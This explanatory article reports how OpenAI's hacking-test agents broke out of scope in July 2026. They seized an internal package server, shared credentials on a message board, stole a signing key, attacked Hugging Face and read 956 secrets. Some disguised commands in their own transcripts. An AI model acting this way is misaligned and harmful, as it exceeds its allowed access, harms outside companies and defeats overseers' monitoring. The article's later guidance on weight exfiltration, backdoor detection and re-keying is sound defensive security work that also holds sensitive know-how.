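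There were too many actions to analyze by hand, with 7,677 on a single Saturday. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

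Running the model in-house also kept the logs, which were full of working credentials, inside the company. But the blocked requests had presumably already carried some attack data to the commercial providers, and any credentials in that data needed to be rotated even if the providers handled it properly. A company can avoid this exposure if, before any incident, it chooses and tests a model it can run itself.

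A model can misread a log, and Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from decoy activity. In re-keying, missing a stolen credential is much worse than replacing a safe one unnecessarily, because the stolen one keeps working. A team using a model to identify stolen credentials should therefore replace any doubtful ones.

### OpenAI's rebuilt server

OpenAI's agents installed software from an internal package server running JFrog's Artifactory. The server was meant to let the agents work without internet access. According to OpenAI, responders found the server compromised, rebuilt it and lost control of it again.

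| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents get administrator rights on the server and create accounts |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, but they see no need to stop it |
| 5 July | Responders discover the compromise and take the server offline |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server goes online |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents steal the new server's token-signing key |
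| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

The rebuild kept the agents out for less than 47 hours. Responders had revoked the agents' credentials, removed a shared password and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. But OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the new agents could still reach the server, which had another flaw that nobody knew about. In an ordinary eviction, responders cut the intruder's connection before repairing anything, but these intruders were part of OpenAI's own tests, so restarting the tests let them back in.

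The agents had been using the server as a message board to share techniques and credentials. Staff who investigated the 27 June alert knew about the board, but OpenAI says it was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response in early July. To those leaders, the incident looked like a compromised server. Had they known about the board, they might have seen that a large group of agents could teach one another other ways to break in.

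#### A stolen key that another group found

On 13 July, agents stole a signing key that let them forge an administrator's token for the server. They left the key, the means to decrypt it and the code for forging tokens in a part of the server's storage that anyone on the network could read without signing in. Six days later, agents running on a different model in a separate test found these files and made themselves administrators.

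Before 19 July, a malware search of the server could have found nothing while the stolen signing key still worked. OpenAI notes that the agents needed no persistent implant because they could create new administrator credentials. Only replacing the signing key would have shut them out, and OpenAI did not yet know that anyone had taken it. Evicting the original thieves would not have stopped the second group, which had played no part in the theft.

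### What OpenAI lost and replaced

On 19 July the agents moved on from the package server and gained administrator rights over the Kubernetes cluster. They also read 956 secrets in the cloud service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys for its research systems, including master keys for the package server and credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. They read the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert, and almost three hours before responders began stopping the tests.

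Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, removed six of the agents' programs, and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. OpenAI reinstalled the compromised nodes and started rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. It then removed Artifactory from the research environment, which dealt with the product's known flaws and any others that remained.

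OpenAI describes this clean-up in detail but does not say whether it replaced the 956 secrets. It probably did, since it had revoked credentials after the smaller compromise in early July. The rebuild itself is no evidence that the secrets are safe, because rebuilding a cluster doesn't change a password that another system accepts. The monitoring credentials should have come early in any rotation because, depending on the rights they grant, someone holding them might be able to interfere with the tool OpenAI relied on to detect further intrusions.

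OpenAI also restricted the model that had done most of the hacking. It moved the model's checkpoints (saved versions of its weights) to restricted storage, deleted available copies from their original locations and began re-keying them. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with this family of models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. In August it was adding separate layers of network restrictions and decoys that raise an alert, and developing a way to halt tests quickly. It had also expanded the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding anything worrying. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that claim when the warning signs were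 already known.

### How OpenAI learned of its own role

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating the alert on its package server, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account.

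When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison, a programmer who built a timeline from OpenAI's public presentation, calls this his favourite detail of the case.

OpenAI's alert had not indicated a connection to Hugging Face. Two companies found the connection by comparing lists of stolen credentials. Victims often keep such lists private, but a company that reports each stolen credential to its issuer may learn about a part of the attack missing from its own logs.

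### What the outside reviews covered

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* as a joint report for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

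These figures support the companies' accounts of a large, coordinated attack. They provide little information about recovery, because the investigation's scope excluded the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July and the clean-up. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text.

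Wijk and colleagues report that their data lacked a small fraction of the activity related to the attack. The transcripts were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent disguised one command as another, always on a small scale.

OpenAI says no attempt it observed to manipulate these records changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if the logs accurately recorded the command an agent submitted but a different command ran. A list of stolen secrets drawn only from transcripts could then miss one that an agent read through a disguised command. Investigators can check the list against the logs of the service that stores the secrets, which separately records each time a secret is read.

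OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but outsiders know the results only through OpenAI's own report. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists too, but in late July noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as an open question. HiddenLayer worked from public data, so it could study what the agents had left in public repositories but not secrets they had read and never published.

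## What an AI lab must re-key before it trusts its model weights again

After the July intrusions, OpenAI began re-keying the checkpoints of the model that had done most of the hacking. A lab that has lost its identity system has to find out whether anyone copied its weights, whether anyone altered them, and who can reach them now. Re-keying settles only the last question. Answering the other two depends mostly on records the lab made before or during the intrusion, and some labs won't have made them.

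### Whether anyone copied the weights

Frontier models are so large that a thief needs time to move them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, points out that such models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice and prevent.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 TB. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours. A thief can save time by first rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to 500 GB and usually reduces the model's ability only slightly.

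| Outbound speed | Full model, 2 TB | Rounded to 4 bits, 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

Investigators can look for such a transfer in flow records, as Hugging Face did. The most useful records come from the edge of the network where the weights are stored. If the intruder had access for 30 days and the records show a total of 60 GB leaving that network over all connections in that time, no complete copy left that way. The file would be 125 GB even at one bit per parameter, which would ruin most models.

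Records from the company's main internet connection are much weaker evidence. If the lab normally sends 50 TB a day to customers and partners, a thief who spreads 2 TB over 30 days adds 67 GB a day, or 0.13%, which is too small to notice in the daily total.

Flow records also cannot rule out the loss of anything small. A model with 8 billion parameters is only 16 GB. RAND notes that a model's architecture is even smaller and that an engineer can leave with it memorized.

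Weights can be copied without crossing the lab's own network. An intruder with the right storage credentials can have the cloud provider copy the file directly into another customer's account. Only the provider's log of individual file reads would record that, and customers often have to turn this log on themselves. An insider can also carry the weights out on a disk. Weights may also be in places the investigators did not think to check. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops.

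#### Limits on outbound traffic

A physical limit on outbound traffic gives better evidence than a log, because an intruder can't delete it afterwards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for labs that expect attacks by the most capable states, proposes hardware that caps how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. If the cap is 1 Mbit/s, at most 324 GB can leave in 30 days, which is less than a four-bit copy of the example model.

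The cap works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A lab whose model writes a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day for the public sends out roughly 4 TB of text, twice the size of the model. In 2024, some of RAND's experts thought limits of this kind were extremely useful, while others said they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

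An intruder could hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers from a busy public service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the model would have produced the answers a server sends. The aim is to make covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. This would also help a lab after an intrusion, because an intruder who had access only briefly would be less likely to have stolen the weights this way.

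If the records can't rule out that someone copied the weights, the lab should plan as if someone did. RAND points out that whoever has a copy can run it without any restrictions or monitoring. The lab may have to warn governments about what the model can do.

### Whether anyone altered them

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that altered weights can make a model perform worse or serve a targeted attack. The lab can check for changes by comparing each file's digest with the expected one, as Hugging Face did with its software. A server that reads 1 GB a second can read 2 TB of weights in 33 minutes, and the digests for a 1,000-file model fit on about 20 printed pages.

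The harder part is finding a list of digests that the intruder could not have edited. The list has to come from somewhere the compromised identity system did not control, such as a write-once archive with its own administrators or a paper printout. A lab without such a list may still have a copy of the model at a partner company that uses separate accounts. If the partner received its copy in May, comparing the two copies shows whether the lab's file has changed since then.

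A digital signature on a weights file shows which key signed it, but it is evidence that the lab approved the file only if that key stayed secret. An intruder who could use the lab's signing key could sign an altered model and backdate the signature. The lab then cannot tell genuine signatures made before the compromise from forgeries, unless an outside service recorded when each one was made.

#### What a matching digest leaves open

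A digest can reveal only changes made after it was recorded. Suppose an intruder entered a lab on 1 March, and the lab discovered the intrusion on 2 April.

| Date | What the lab did | Could the intruder have affected the result? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Finished the main training run | No |
| 11 February | Recorded the checkpoint's digest in a write-once archive | No |
| 5–20 March | Fine-tuned the model on new data | Yes, through the data, the code or the starting checkpoint |
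| 21 March | Recorded the finished model's digest | The digest is accurate, but may describe a tampered model |

On 2 April both digests match, which is strong evidence that the February checkpoint is the one the lab trained. For the finished model, the match shows only that nobody has changed the file since 21 March. If the intruder added examples to the fine-tuning data on 8 March, the lab trained the model on them and then recorded the digest of the altered model.

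To trust the March model, the lab needs a provenance record of the data, code and starting checkpoint used in each stage of training. Investigators can then compare the data with a copy from before 1 March and read every later change to the code. RAND's fourth security level requires a provenance standard for the software a lab uses, but RAND's report does not cover the protection of training data.

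Without that record, returning to an earlier checkpoint is usually safer than investigating the suspect one. The lab can discard the March model and repeat 15 days of fine-tuning from the February checkpoint, using data it has checked. The choice would be much worse if the intruder had arrived the previous autumn, during the main training run, because the last clean checkpoint could then be months of training behind. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

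The lab can also replay part of a run by loading a saved checkpoint, repeating the next thousand steps with the recorded data and code, and comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. Large differences would show that something other than the recorded training changed the model. Small differences are hard to interpret because the same calculation can round slightly differently on different hardware. Replay also can't detect bad data in the recorded dataset.

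#### Testing for planted behaviour

Testing the finished model is not yet a reliable substitute for building it from clean inputs. An intruder can train a model to behave normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, which ordinary tests will almost never include.

Planting a hidden behaviour in a model may take little data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 training documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That behaviour was simple and harmless, and a subtler one might take more documents, but an intruder would need to edit only a tiny part of most datasets.

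Evidence on detection is mixed. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. A lab investigating its own model would have the same access to weights and training data as the successful teams, but those teams also knew there was something to find. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that tries to recover triggers from a model's files. It works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and an intruder who wants the model to write slightly weaker code for one customer would not use that kind of trigger.

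Thiergart and colleagues call the detection of malicious training data an open research problem and say the best available defences are not enough against sophisticated attackers. They want labs to hold outside data in an isolated staging area until it passes screening. This protects less against an intruder with an employee's access rights, who can add data after the screening. Their recommendation to record which version of a detector screened each dataset would help more in a recovery, because a lab can then scan the data again when detectors improve. After an intrusion, the lab should rescan everything the intruder could have edited, starting with the copies it used for training.

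### Why a new master key is not enough

Labs usually protect large files with envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key inside the key-management service encrypts the data key. If W is the weights, d the data key and m the master key, the lab stores two things side by side:

C = E(d, W) and w = E(m, d)

E(k, x) means x encrypted with key k. C is the encrypted file and w is the encrypted data key. To load the model, a server sends w and its own token to the key-management service. If the service accepts the request, it decrypts w and returns the data key d. The server then uses d to decrypt C and keeps the weights in memory.

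The arrangement is convenient because the service handles only a few bytes per file, whatever the file's size. It also means that every server that has loaded the model has held d, so an intruder on any of them could have copied it.

Rotating the master key, which gives it a new version, does little to repair this. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps every earlier version of the key so that customers can still open their old files. AWS therefore says that rotation "doesn't provide any additional security benefits", and recommends it only for customers whose rules require it. According to its developer guide, rotation does not replace data keys, re-encrypt any data, or mitigate the theft of a data key. AWS also leaves existing disk volumes and snapshots under the old version.

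| What the lab does | What changes | Thief who has d | Thief who has only C and w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates the master key | New files use the new version | Can open the current file and any copy | Can open their copy if they regain use of the master key |
| Encrypts d again under a new master key | w | Can open the current file and any copy | Same, while the old master key exists |
| Encrypts the weights again with a new data key | C, w and d | Can open only copies they already have | Same, while the old master key exists |
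| Does this, then deletes the old master key | C, w and d, and nobody can open old files | Can open only copies they already have | Cannot open their copy |

Re-keying protects against a copy that has already been stolen in only one case, shown in the last column. If the thief took the encrypted file but never obtained the data key, deleting the old master key makes the stolen copy useless for as long as the encryption remains unbroken. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies threatened encryption, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, though US officials said that the danger was neither immediate nor general. The warning gives a lab good reason to choose newer algorithms for its new keys.

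Deleting the old key is also dangerous for the lab, because every backup encrypted with it becomes unreadable. A cautious team disables the key a few weeks before deleting it, so that programs that still depend on it fail and reveal files the team forgot. Failed requests in the key-management log may also come from the intruder.

A server that has already loaded the model can keep using it for days after the lab disables the master key, and so can an intruder on that server. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that disabling the key takes effect only when something needs that key again. The lab has to restart its servers from clean installations to remove the old data key from their memory.

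#### Re-encrypting the files

AWS says a customer has to read a stored file and write it again to change its key. Re-encrypting the example model this way takes about half an hour at 1 GB per second. A lab with 500 TB of checkpoints and variants needs about 14 hours at 10 GB per second.

Finding every copy of the weights takes longer than re-encrypting them. Versioned storage keeps the old encrypted file after the lab writes the new one. Clusters have decrypted copies on local disks, evaluation teams have their own copies, and some copies are on laptops. RAND's second security level includes moving all copies onto a few monitored systems, and RAND warns that a thief needs only one poorly protected copy. A lab that did this before the intrusion has a list to work through, but otherwise the search will take weeks and the lab may never be sure that it found every copy.

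The server that re-encrypts the weights must hold both the unencrypted weights and the new data key, so the lab needs clean machines before this step.

### The order for an example lab

A hypothetical lab has 900 employees and one identity provider for all of them. It keeps its weights in cloud storage and in its own data centre, runs four Kubernetes clusters, and has several hundred AI agents writing code and running experiments. An intruder has controlled the identity provider for three weeks.

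The lab first uses an emergency account and a clean laptop to put temporary holds in place. It blocks outbound traffic from the weight storage, changes the master key's policy so that no additional servers can use it, and suspends the agents. It also copies the logs and the list of digests to a place the intruder can't reach. These steps stop further losses while the team works on repairs.

The lab then replaces its secrets in the order of their dependencies, as in any eviction.

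| Order | What the lab replaces | Why it comes here | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency accounts, then the identity provider's administrators and signing keys | Every later step needs an administrator the intruder can't impersonate | Leaving a planted application or recovery phone number |
| 2 | Passwords and firmware of hardware management controllers | They can take over a server that somebody has just reinstalled | One password for the whole fleet |
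| 3 | Build system and code-signing keys | New servers will run what the build system produces | Servers that still accept the old signing key |
| 4 | Cluster certificate authorities and service-account signing keys | Tokens from the clusters unlock the weights | A cloud account that still trusts the old cluster's key |
| 5 | Key-management policy and master keys | The policy can now name clean identities only | Permissions recorded outside the policy |
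| 6 | Storage and backup credentials | The intruder could otherwise overwrite files during the next step | Keys saved in old scripts |
| 7 | Data keys, by re-encrypting the weights | This needs clean servers, policies and storage | Old versions and forgotten copies |
| 8 | AI agents' credentials | The agents use all of the above | Notes that contain old credentials |

#### Servers and code

A hardware management controller is a small computer on a server's main board that lets administrators switch the server on or reinstall it remotely. Reinstalling the operating system does not change the controller, so an intruder who has the controller's password can take over the server again. Before the lab rebuilds its servers, it has to put their controllers on a separate network, reload the controllers' firmware and give each one its own password.

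Each rebuilt server then needs software, and it relies on a code-signing key to confirm that a program came from the lab's build system. An intruder who copied the key can sign their own program, and a server that accepts the old public key will run it. The team therefore rebuilds the build system from reviewed source code, creates a new signing key, and removes the old public key from every server. Staff should also rebuild programs that the old system produced during the intrusion, even if their signatures are valid. The July agents had a build system at Hugging Face run a command for them, so an attack through the build system is realistic.

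#### Clusters

An intruder can forge identities in a Kubernetes cluster with the certificate authority's key, which signs certificates for administrators and nodes, or the service-account key, which signs the tokens that programs use. Kubernetes cannot revoke a single administrator's certificate, so an intruder who obtained one can use it until it expires or the lab replaces the authority. Building new clusters is often simpler than replacing these keys in a running one, and it removes any programs the intruder left behind.

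The lab also has to update the cluster's registration with its cloud provider. Cloud services accept a cluster's tokens because someone registered the cluster's public key with them, much as a Microsoft 365 tenant trusts a company's sign-in server. If the old registration remains, an attacker can still use a token forged with the old cluster's signing key to request the data key.

#### The key-management service

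It is better to create a new master key in a separate cloud account, with administrators who do not sign in through the staff identity provider, than to clean the old one. If the team keeps the old key, it reads the key's policy and removes every identity it can't explain. It also checks for grants, which AWS stores separately from the policy and which can let an identity decrypt.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two further protections. Two people would have to approve any operation on the keys that protect the most capable models, which the lab could enforce by splitting each key so that neither person can use it alone. AI chips would also have to prove what software they started with before they receive sensitive data. A lab could make its key-management service require that proof as well as a token. An intruder who can forge a server's identity would still fail to get a key, because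 their machine is not running the approved software.

Such proofs rely on identity keys that the manufacturer builds into each chip and that nobody can replace. If an intruder extracts a key, the lab has to remove that chip from its list of trusted hardware.

#### AI agents

Agents belong on the list because they may hold as many credentials as an administrator and can use them faster. An agent may also write a secret into a file or a message, where another agent or an intruder can find it later, as happened with the package server's signing key at OpenAI.

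The lab revokes the agents' credentials on the first day and reissues them last. Each agent's new credential should cover one task, expire when the task ends, and give no access to weights. Agents should also restart without their old notes, which may contain working passwords or instructions written by the intruder. This loses some work in progress, but keeping the notes would mean reading every one.

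### What the lab can keep running

Evicting an intruder can take a network offline for three to five days, and an AI lab pays for its chips even when they are idle. If it has 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, five idle days cost $24 million. If it earns $50 million a day selling access to its models, closing that service for five days would lose $250 million in revenue, not counting customers who move to a competitor.

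The lab probably doesn't have to shut down its service while it re-keys. Servers that have already loaded a released model don't need the key-management service until they restart, so they can keep answering customers during most of the work. Keeping them running is reasonable if the serving cluster had its own administrators and the intruder never reached it. The lab freezes all changes to that cluster, allows only customer traffic out, and moves customers to rebuilt servers in groups. If the intruder did reach the cluster, keeping it running leaves them with access to the weights in its memory. A lab that sells its models through another company's cloud may be able to send customers there, provided the partner's copy of the weights is protected by the partner's own accounts.

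The lab does not need to re-key models it has already published as open weights, because they no longer need to be secret. Users still need to know that the files are unaltered, which anyone can check against digests published earlier.

Deciding whether to stop a large training run is harder. The run does not need the internet, so the lab could let it continue on an isolated network and treat new checkpoints as suspect until investigators had cleared the code and data. If the checkpoints turn out clean, the lab has saved five days of training. If not, it discards them and has lost little more than the electricity, since the chips would have been idle. However, an intruder's program could still be running on the machines that hold the weights, and could send them out through a connection the lab missed. For its most capable unreleased model, a lab should stop the run and restart it later from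 the last good checkpoint.

The lab has to stop its agents, hold new releases, and suspend researchers' access to unreleased weights until the re-encryption is complete. This pause will be unpopular. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* quotes Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". It also reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Labs that separate their clusters and accounts in advance will lose less when they have to stop, which makes separation easier to justify to managers who care mainly about speed.

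### What published standards require

RAND's 2024 security levels are still the usual yardstick. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels cover theft prevention, and the report explicitly excludes model integrity, model availability, and plans for limiting harm after a theft.

A few of its measures would help in a recovery. Level 1 includes tools for quickly removing compromised devices and accounts, level 2 includes funding for rapid incident response, and level 3 includes frequent comparisons of systems with a known good configuration. None of them covers the order in which a lab should replace its keys or how to decide whether a model is safe to use again.

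One level 5 measure could make recovery harder. RAND calls for an irrecoverable key policy, with no alternative access or way to retrieve keys. This removes a route a thief could use, but a lab whose key-management service was destroyed, as Maersk's domain controllers were, would lose its weights permanently. The lab could keep a second copy of the weights elsewhere under a different key, without making either key recoverable, but it would then have to guard and re-encrypt that copy too.

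Later work goes further on integrity than on recovery:

- In a guide to security controls for AI, RAND recommends backing up model weights regularly in secure locations, so that an organization can recover them after a compromise. To choose a clean backup, the lab also needs the digests and dates described above.
- Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a US national programme that would protect AI systems against sabotage and malicious modification as well as theft.
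- RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes level 5 facilities for running trained models, with one-way data links and protection for integrity as well as secrecy. It says that they can be built with proven technology, whereas RAND considered level 5 impossible in 2024.
- A further RAND report extends the levels to algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model. These are the hardest thing to protect after the event, because a lab can't re-key an idea.

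Thiergart and colleagues published their SL5 draft in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. It adds requirements to ten families of controls in NIST's general catalogue, but not to incident response or contingency planning, the two families most concerned with recovery. The draft deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and relies on existing high-security rules for the rest. Those rules cover incident response and recovery, but not problems specific to weights, such as tampering with a model before the lab recorded its digest.

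*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) has a similar gap. It tells developers to protect unreleased weights with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or an equivalent. That framework's main functions include recovery, so a developer who follows it will have a recovery plan, but not necessarily one that covers its models.

#### The labs' own commitments

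Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which AI developers set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures from a RAND report "if and when" its models show dangerous abilities. The measures, hardened storage and internal compartments, are meant to keep thieves out. The paper gives the developer no marks for measurable security thresholds.

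Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was limiting the outbound bandwidth of the systems that hold its weights. The limit would make theft harder and produce the evidence a lab needs after a compromise to judge whether its weights were copied.

In December 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* reported that reviews had found both labs' protection inadequate against sophisticated attacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both labs at RAND's level 3 or below. Newsit attributes the rating to two unnamed people, but Anthropic's August risk report supports it. Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against state hackers with advanced techniques and sophisticated insiders, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. OpenAI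 says it has many layers of protection.

Labs that don't expect to keep out a capable state have all the more reason to plan how they would recover from a breach, yet the commitments described here are about prevention. A regulator could ask each lab to run a yearly recovery test. The lab would assume that its identity provider had been compromised, re-encrypt its most capable model on rebuilt servers, check the digests against a record held outside the company, and report how long this took and how many unlisted copies it found.
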